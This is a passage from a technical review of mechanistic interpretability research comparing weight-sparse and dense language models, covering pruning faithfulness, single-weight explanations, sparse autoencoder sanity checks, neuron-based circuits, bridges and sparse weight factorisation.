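Drori looked for that second kind of failure in the replication of weight-sparse training mentioned earlier. The work, part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, used three tasks drawn from simple stories. In the first, the model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. In the second, a sentence has two names, and the model chooses "him" or "her" to refer to the first person named. In the third, it chooses between a full stop and a question mark.

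The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a narrower margin. Drori counted nodes, so these differences don't come from sparse models having fewer weights between the same nodes. Without the models' pretraining losses, we can't tell from this experiment whether the advantage holds at equal capability.

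Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the task with more than 95% accuracy. That is more than the roughly 10 nodes needed for the real pronoun task, but still very few for a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

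This can happen because choosing a mask takes far more information than listing the right answers. Selecting 30 nodes from about 10,000 takes about 290 bits, while a complete list of the right answers takes 10 bits, since the task has ten names and two possible answers. Optimizing the mask can therefore produce a solution from whatever the model contains, particularly since the model already represents gender.

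Circuits for the real tasks were sometimes misleading too. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last word back to the name. In the pruned model, it attended to all words equally, because the circuit contained none of the nodes that direct its attention. The circuit still worked because the information it moved came only from nodes that respond to names, but a reader would miss how the model finds the name. Other nodes changed their meaning, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full model.

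The most direct test used new prompts. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these properly, by using the first name's gender, or by a shortcut, such as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names have the same gender, the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The full model gave the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.81 on such sentences. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. They had the right size and task loss but described a computation that the model wasn't relying on.

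Part of the problem may lie in normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the output. A pruned model writes less to the stream, so the final normalisation amplifies what is left, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scales at the full model's values, circuits became much larger. These circuits generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so fixing the scales doesn't solve the problem.

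Drori concludes that the results show a flaw in the pruning method but are weak evidence on whether weight-sparse training is promising. They also don't transfer directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori replaced removed nodes with zero rather than with their average (mean ablation). Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added around 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. It is still unknown whether sparse models keep their advantage under a pruning method that finds faithful circuits.

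One of the researchers behind parameter decomposition, the approach that Bushnaq and colleagues used to split weight matrices into simple pieces, replied that the group had seen similar failures when pruning its own graphs. A method that removes a very large number of nodes at once can choose them so that their effects cancel. The researcher suggested removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary picks to do the most damage. A circuit that depends on such a cancellation would fail for some of these subsets. An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts, so the group makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts.

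This resembles *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test that Gao and colleagues regard as the eventual standard. It requires a circuit to keep working when each supposedly irrelevant node takes values from other, randomly chosen text. In early experiments, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unusual activations should hurt performance more often than they help. Drori's nonsense task weakens that argument, since a search over thousands of nodes can find the rare cases where unusual activations help.

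It isn't clear which side of a matched pair this favours. A sparse model is usually wider than a dense model with the same loss, and each doubling of the number of nodes gives the mask about one more bit of freedom for every node it keeps. But in a dense model each node affects almost everything downstream, so there are more effects to cancel against one another. As an easy control, an experimenter could run the nonsense task on both models and report how much smaller the real task's circuit is than the nonsense task's in each.

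### One weight at a time

Explaining weights one at a time avoids pruning the model to a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove a single MLP weight and record where in a text the model's predictions change most. They then give a language model the contexts that account for 90% of the change, and it writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. For example, a rule might check whether the current token is "import" or "from".

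To score a rule $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, then do the reverse. Let $\Delta$ be the rise in loss from removing the weight completely, $\Delta_f$ the rise that remains when the weight works only where the rule holds, and $\Delta_{\neg f}$ the rise when it works only where the rule does not hold. The score is

$$\min\!\Big(1-\frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta},\ \frac{\Delta_{\neg f}}{\Delta}\Big).$$

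A weight's score is high only if nearly all of its effect occurs where the rule predicts. The weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and the rule covers no more than half of all positions. The strictest version of the test requires the average score on ten new texts to pass reliably.

| Model | Same text as the rule | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
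| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Stricter testing lowers every figure but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. A workshop abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, based on a single new text. The rates also shift by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same.

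These percentages leave out the weights that are exactly zero. The sparse model trained on stories has about 2% nonzero weights, and its dense partner has the same architecture. For every 1,000 weights in the dense model, about 15 pass the strictest test and 985 do not. The corresponding part of the sparse model has only 20 nonzero weights, of which about 2 pass and 18 do not. The dense model has more explained weights, but it also has about 55 times as many unexplained ones. The number of unexplained weights is closer to what someone trying to understand a whole model cares about, and it favours the sparse model far more than the percentages do.

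The test is less fair to dense models in another respect. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one hardly changes the loss. Almost none of the dense models' weights had effects in the range where explanations worked best, and the smallest effects are lost in numerical noise. If the superposition hypothesis is right, single weights are also a poor unit for analyzing a dense model. Better counterparts would be the connections between transcoder features or the components found by parameter decomposition. An experimenter could remove these one at a time and score rules for them in the same way.

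Capability may also affect the result. The rules refer to particular tokens and their neighbours, so they can't express ideas such as whether a phrase refers to a person. If a more capable model has more weights that depend on meaning, the test will count them as uninterpretable even when a person could describe them easily. This could account for part of the gap in the stories pair, which isn't matched on loss. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.

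### Can random features score as well?

Automated interpretability scores seem easier to apply to both sides because the procedure is the same for a neuron and an SAE feature, but a good score may require very little learning.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first fixes the decoder at random directions, so the SAE can learn only when to use each one. The second fixes the encoder at random, so the SAE can't learn what each feature responds to, apart from a threshold. The third trains the decoder but keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time, on the residual stream in the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

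| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The handicapped SAEs are only partly random. Each of the first two still trains half of the network. In the third, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of up to about 0.6 to some meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A good score for this version shows that severely restricting what the SAE can learn barely changes the scores, but it doesn't prove that features are arbitrary.

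An experiment with artificial data gives more direct evidence, because the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active in each, and trained SAEs with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, which seems realistic for language, the TopK autoencoder recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

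In one of the few matched comparisons that include an SAE, Mack and colleagues' dense model with a TopK SAE scored 0.063 higher on automated interpretability than their natively sparse model. That lead is about twice the gap between trained and partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks*. The two studies use different models and set-ups, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but most of the SAE's lead might come from properties that a partly random dictionary would share.

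Rarity is one such property. With 160 of 73,728 features active, the average feature responds to about 0.2% of tokens, and the texts that activate it most strongly may have something obvious in common whatever its direction. The same could apply to the Sparse Transformer that scored 0.866, whose neurons are each active on about 0.1% of tokens on average. That experiment compared it only with dense models, whose neurons can be active far more often. The experimenter could control for rarity by comparing units that are active equally often, and by training a second sparse model with its neurons' input weights frozen at random values. If this second model scored nearly as well, the score would be measuring sparsity rather than understanding.

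The score also doesn't account for what the units fail to capture. An SAE's score averages over its features, with no penalty for reconstruction error, while a natively sparse model's score averages over the neurons the model itself computes with. One remedy is to report the score with the spliced loss, which is the dense model's loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations.

### Which units should represent the dense model?

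All of this assumes that an SAE gives the best available reading of a dense model. Arora and colleagues tested that assumption for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars *have*". They ranked units by their estimated effect, kept the top $k$, and replaced the others with their averages. If $s$ is the average gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb, the circuit's faithfulness is

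$$\frac{s_{\text{circuit}}-s_{\text{nothing}}}{s_{\text{model}}-s_{\text{nothing}}},$$

where $s_{\text{nothing}}$ is the gap when all units take their average values. A perfect circuit scores 1.

About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, about as many as were needed with SAE features. Earlier studies had made neurons look worse, partly because they examined the MLP's output after its last linear map, where no coordinate has a special role. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each unit's effect closed most of the remaining gap with SAE features. Pruned neurons have also done well as replacements for transcoders, as described in the discussion of splicing.

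These circuits are sparse in nodes but not in edges. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness, while the circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse models have a few thousand at most. The two counts differ because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, leave the attention layers running outside the circuit, and measure estimated influence between neurons, whereas Gao and colleagues count weights. Even so, the result suggests that weight-sparse training has most to offer in reducing the number of connections. An ordinary model may already use a manageable number of neurons for a simple task, but there are far too many connections among them to follow.

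The researcher who proposed adversarial ablations suspected that recent neuron results might have the same weakness as the pruned circuits, but hadn't checked. Drori expected ranking by estimated effect to be safer than learned masks, because it doesn't directly optimise the loss on the task. Arora and colleagues also changed the activations of groups of neurons to see whether the output changed as predicted. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they put in six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals, and interventions on five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. But they chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

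Circuit size may be the wrong measure of interpretability for some of what dense models do. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A circuit for that fact would be rated as complex because it has many nodes, even if each node were easy to interpret.

The standard for a readable neuron has also changed. A 2023 OpenAI project judged only about 2% of neurons readable, according to IBTimes UK. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* (a neuron's positive or negative side) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the debate, points out that the two figures are not directly comparable because the model, the unit and the definition of success all changed. The 90% figure therefore does not show that the dense model is easier to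 understand than a sparse model in which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could explain 15% of the weights.

In a matched pair, the dense model therefore needs to be read twice, once through its SAE and once through its own neurons. Reading the neurons doesn't raise the loss as splicing in an SAE does, provided the model runs intact, so the experimenter can match the model on its ordinary loss. Gao and colleagues already read their dense baseline this way, using learned masks and post-activation neurons, so the 100-fold improvement that Arora and colleagues report would not shrink its circuits.

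Tests of practical use depend less on what counts as a unit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in ordinary models from their descriptions and top-activating texts, without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering the models' behaviour with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. An experimenter could give an auditor the same detection and steering tasks with SAE features, dense neurons and the units of a natively sparse model, and compare the results.

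## Can both members of the pair be made from one model?

Two models with the same loss can differ in their training data, random seeds and learned features. Researchers can remove some of these differences by making one model from the other. They have trained a sparse model to match a dense one, removed most of a dense model's attention connections, converted a dense model's weights into sparse ones, and compressed a sparse layer into a dense one.

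### Bridges between a dense model and a sparse one

Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse models alongside an existing dense model. They placed a *bridge* between the sparse and dense models before every attention module and MLP. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which converts the dense model's residual stream $h_i^{d}$ into the sparse model's $h_i^{s}$, and a decoder $g_i$, which converts it back. The encoder applies a linear map and keeps only the largest entries of the result, and the decoder is a linear map.

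The sparse model still trains on next-token prediction, but with three extra terms in its loss. A reconstruction term penalises bad translations in both directions:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),h_i^{s}\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),h_i^{d}\big),$$

where NMSE is a normalised squared error. Two KL terms penalise hybrid runs whose predictions differ from the dense model's own predictions $y^{d}$:

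$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\,S_i(f_i(h_i^{d}))\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\,D_i(g_i(h_i^{s}))\big).$$

Here $S_i$ and $D_i$ stand for the sparse and dense models from point $i$ onwards. A hybrid run starts in one model and finishes in the other, in either order. A four-layer model has eight sublayers, so there are 256 ways to choose a dense or sparse version of each. Training covers only the runs with a single switch. Runs that switch more than once could fail as several spliced SAEs do, with the error from each translation disrupting the next.

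Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge is a kind of SAE. An ordinary SAE can use any features that help it reconstruct the activations, but a bridge's features have to be the residual-stream activations of a second language model, which computes them layer by layer through a small number of nonzero weights. This gives the features fixed connections from one layer to the next, which ordinary SAE features lack. The drawback is a small dictionary, because the sparse models have thousands of residual coordinates, while large SAEs have millions of features.

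This design uses the same text for both models and pushes them towards the same representation at every bridge, but it does not make them equally capable. The sparse model can have a higher loss than the dense one when it runs alone, so an experimenter still has to measure both losses. A third loss, measured with $g_i(f_i(h_i^{d}))$ spliced into the dense model, would allow a direct comparison with an ordinary SAE of the same size. None of the bridge terms trains that round trip directly, so it might do worse than the other results suggest.

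### Two steering tests

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in a sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense model. Both models had four layers. For each token $t$, they took the difference $\delta_t$ between the channel's activation on an altered prompt and on the original, and multiplied it by the bridge's direction $w$ for that channel. The dense activation became

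$$h'_t=h_t+\alpha\,\delta_t\,w,$$

with a steering strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They applied the change after normalisation and rescaled $w$ to allow for the different sizes of the two models' residual streams.

In one test, the channel distinguished single from double quotation marks. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote. When the researchers moved the channel towards its value for a single quote, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the other test, the model had to write a colon after `while True` but a new line after `return True`. Steering a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as "if" and "while" made a colon more likely after `return True`, but the probability rose less steeply.

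The quotation result shows that the dense model's later layers respond to a direction identified using the sparse model, but not that the rest of the sparse circuit has a counterpart in the dense model. The weaker colon result could mean that the bridge translated the channel poorly, or that the dense model also stores the information in other directions. The researchers chose both channels by hand and describe the work as preliminary. Repeating the tests with features from an ordinary SAE on the same dense model would show whether using the sparse model adds anything.

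Bridges also don't reduce the compute needed for weight-sparse training. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception or refusals. The code released with *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* includes bridge training and can serve as a starting point.

### Closing a dense model's attention connections

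It is much cheaper to begin with the dense model's own weights. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, a revised version of the work on gated attention described earlier, give more detail on how their sparse models differ from the originals. Their training solves

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \Big[\sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell|+\lambda\,(L-\tau)\Big],$$

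where $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open connections between token positions in layer $\ell$, $L$ is the model's loss, $\tau$ is the highest loss the researchers will accept, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The multiplier $\lambda$ falls while the loss is below $\tau$, which gives more weight to closing connections, and rises when the loss goes above it.

GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo-7B each kept less than 0.5% of their attention connections, with only a small rise in loss. The training on one H100 chip took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo.

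To measure circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much each affected the model's preference for the right answer. They then added heads in rank order until the circuit accounted for 90% of that preference, and did the same for individual connections. The reductions given earlier are the largest they found, and the smallest were 1.4 times fewer heads and 5.4 times fewer connections. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the circuit shrank from 61 heads to 9.

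They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2, which makes this one of the few comparisons with a learned dictionary on each side. For each link between two transcoder features, they counted the attention components needed to explain 90% of it. The sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions. The two versions have nearly the same intact loss, but they did not match the two on spliced loss. The result concerns only how information moves between positions, since the MLPs remain dense in both.

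The original and sparse GPT-2 are less closely matched than their losses suggest, because only the sparse model received extra training. It trained for 1.2 million steps, each on at least 256 sequences of 64 tokens, for a total of about 20 billion tokens or more. The original model might also have improved with that much more training on the same text, in which case sparsity raises the loss by more than the 0.02 nats measured. Draye and colleagues ran a smaller but better controlled experiment, fine-tuning a dense and a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B on the same 5 billion tokens, with contexts of 8,192 tokens. The two had comparable losses. On two tests of finding a hidden item in a long text, the dense model scored 0.918 and 0.925, and the sparse one scored 0.919 and 0.922.

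This design does not keep the mechanism the same in both models. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2, 40–50% were the same. How far that exceeds chance depends on how many heads they compared. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random sets of 60 would share about 42% of their members on average, while sets of 10 would share only 7%. For single connections, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads.

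Draye and colleagues expected this, since they wanted training to reorganise the computation. It doesn't undermine a matched comparison, which needs only two models of equal capability. But the original model may not use a circuit found in the sparse one.

### Rewriting the weights as sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to stay closer to the original computation. They replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse matrices, chosen to reproduce the layer's output on a small sample of text:

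$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW-hAB\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad \lVert A\rVert_0+\lVert B\rVert_0\le K .$$

Here $h$ is the input to the matrix, and $L_0$ counts nonzero weights. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form one unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit's activation is a weighted sum with no threshold, so unlike an SAE feature, it is active on almost every token.

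In the simplest experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP output matrix in GPT-2 Small with sparse factors and compared them with transcoders for the same matrix. They accepted a pair only if the losses agreed to within 0.001 nats. The sparse factors had half as many nonzero weights as the original matrix and raised the loss by 0.0009 nats after fitting on about 16,000 tokens. The transcoders, trained on 2 million tokens, raised it by 0.0005 and 0.0010 nats. On all four tasks, circuits made from the sparse factors needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to preserve the same share of performance. Results were similar in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B.

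Much of this advantage comes from counting connections rather than units. On a task where the model must choose a later year than the one in the prompt, one circuit of sparse factors used 12,303 connections and the transcoder's used 184,320. This example used a sparser version whose loss had risen by 0.008 nats, so it falls outside the loss-matched comparison. Each transcoder feature for this matrix connects to all 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so 184,320 connections amount to 48 features. The sparse units average 768 connections each, so their circuit has about 16 units. The transcoder's circuit therefore has 15 times as many connections because it has roughly three times as many units and five times as many connections per unit.

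Yan and colleagues also tried two exact factorisations with dense factors, and both needed more connections than the sparse one, so splitting the matrix is not enough by itself to produce the smaller circuits. The advantage of sparse factors is less clear against a transcoder used in the usual way, to replace a whole MLP. In that setting, the sparse factors often needed fewer connections to find the units whose removal damages performance, but the transcoder was competitive in several other comparisons.

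Matching on loss is also a weak test when only one matrix changes. In Qwen3.5-27B, even the sparser factors lowered the loss by 0.0004 nats, which suggests that many different replacements for that matrix could have passed.

### A sparse version of GPT-2 against a natively sparse model

Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, keeping 26.8 million nonzero weights out of about 85 million. The errors accumulated, and the loss was 3.90 nats. Fine-tuning the nonzero values while keeping the zeros fixed reduced it to 3.44. For comparison, they trained a weight-sparse model from scratch with the same dimensions and almost exactly the same number of nonzero weights. Its loss was 3.45 nats.

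The models in this pair match on loss, tokenizer and number of nonzero weights at once, which is rare. The factorised model took 20.6 million tokens to make and the natively sparse one took 2.9 billion. The 20.6 million excludes GPT-2's pretraining, which is reasonable for someone who already has GPT-2 but not for someone deciding what to train.

The natively sparse model had also not finished training. Its schedule ran to 5 billion tokens and a final density of 20%, but Yan and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint, in which 32% of the weights were nonzero. By their formula, the learning rate at that point was still about three-quarters of its peak. A run planned to end at 32% density would probably have reached a lower loss. Yan and colleagues also turned off activation sparsity, although Gao and colleagues had found that a moderate amount helps.

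The circuits were broadly similar in size on the year task and on a task of choosing a pronoun. On the other two tasks, naming the person who receives something and completing the documentation of a Python function, removing the natively sparse model's circuit barely hurt its performance and sometimes improved it. There are two simpler explanations for this than a failure of sparse pretraining. First, Yan and colleagues let the search choose only MLP neurons in that model, but both tasks involve copying a name from earlier in the text, which relies on attention. Second, the model may already have been poor at the tasks, since equal loss does not guarantee equal skill, in which case it had little performance to lose. Reporting each model's score before pruning would help distinguish these explanations.

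Neither model is sparse enough to trace by hand. At a density of 32%, a neuron in the natively sparse model has about 480 connections on average, compared with a handful in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. The factors are also not unique. Yan and colleagues warn that different calibration text, starting values or sparsity budgets can give different units, so a small circuit may depend partly on the particular factorisation used.

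### Looking for units that are already known

With an ordinary dense model, nobody can check whether an SAE has found the right features, because nobody knows what they are. The Sparse Transformer allows a check. Eight neurons are active in each of its MLPs on each token, and each active neuron adds a known vector to the output. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on its middle layer and tested how well they recovered the 8,192 neurons' output vectors $v_i$. For each true vector they found the closest learned direction $r_j$ and averaged the cosine similarities:

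$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(v_i,r_j).$$

The transcoder scored a cosine similarity of 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, which correspond to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. Random directions would score about 0.24, because each true vector is matched to the closest of 8,192 candidates in only 256 dimensions. The transcoder did much better than the SAE, but its closest matches were still, on average, far from the true vectors.

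The conditions suited the SAE unusually well. It had exactly as many features as the layer has neurons and the same number active per token, and every output really was a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list. A researcher with an ordinary model knows none of this. Korznikov and colleagues also varied the number of active features and the type of dictionary, with three random seeds for each setting. (BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, where TopK fixes it for each token.)

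| Type of dictionary | Active features | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK | 8 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK | 16 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK | 8 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka | 8 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The transcoder performed better every time, including in settings where its rule for choosing active features differed from the layer's own. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the transcoder's task. An SAE is trained only on the layer's output, and many sets of directions can reconstruct an output well. A transcoder predicts the output from the input, so it must also learn which inputs make each neuron active.

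The SAE's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, so an SAE can reconstruct a layer closely without finding the units that produced it. If a dense model read through an SAE has larger circuits than a natively sparse model, the dense model's computation may therefore be more complicated, or the SAE may have divided it up badly. The Sparse Transformer could help distinguish these explanations, because an experimenter can find circuits in it using its own neurons and again using SAE features. Both sets of circuits would describe the same model, so with the SAE's errors left in place there would be no difference in capability to correct for.

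The average may make the SAE look worse than it is in practice. It counts neurons that are almost never active as much as common ones, and in the experiments with artificial data described earlier, SAEs recovered mainly the common directions. Weighting each neuron by how often it is active would show whether the same happened here. There may also be sensible units other than the individual neurons. If two neurons are nearly always active together, a feature that merges them would score lower but could be just as easy to understand.

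### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also made a dense counterpart to the same layer by training a dense MLP to imitate its output with 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the sparse layer has. For each sparse neuron, they measured the average activity of every dense neuron when the sparse one was active, and then did the reverse. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity linked to a sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity linked to a dense one. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after the word "own" and expressions of time after "upon".

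The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of mixing, and the weights are consistent with it. A dense neuron's weight vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the weighted average of its linked sparse neurons' vectors, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

The figure of 150 needs careful interpretation, though. If each sparse neuron is linked to 20 dense neurons, and there are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones, each dense neuron will have about 160 links on average. The measure also tracks which neurons are active together, not which ones cause others to activate. Eight sparse neurons are active at once, so a dense neuron that responds to one of them will appear linked to the other seven. For the same reason, sparse neurons that often occur together would be expected to share dense neurons, as they did.

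This design roughly matches a layer's function, with a normalised error of 0.078, about twice the SAE's. The dense layer was trained only to copy outputs, so the design does not match the language model's loss. An experimenter would have to insert the dense layer into the model and measure how much the loss rises.

The experiment does not establish that ordinary dense models are compressed in this way. If they are, their neurons are a poor guide to the features, and a learned dictionary has to undo the mixing. But the dense layer in the experiment had to copy features that a sparse layer had already learned, whereas a dense model trained on text can learn features that suit its own width. The result is therefore compatible with some researchers' view that ordinary neurons are mostly readable. We can already check this using the dense model with the same loss as the Sparse Transformer, because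 it also has 1,024 neurons per layer. If its neurons were much less mixed than those of the compressed layer, compression would be a misleading picture of ordinary training.

The recovery test also used the sparse layer itself, where the true vectors appear in the output eight at a time. Someone reading a dense model has the harder task of finding them after compression. Training a transcoder on the compressed layer would reproduce that task, and its features could be checked against the original 8,192 neurons, which are the known answer.

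Both experiments cover one layer of a five-layer model trained only on children's stories. Its neurons respond to things such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story, and Korznikov and colleagues say that world knowledge, abstract reasoning and long-range dependencies are beyond a model of this size. A large model may have many more features for each dimension of its residual stream, including features far rarer than any here. That could make recovery harder than these scores suggest, although larger dictionaries and more training data might partly offset this.
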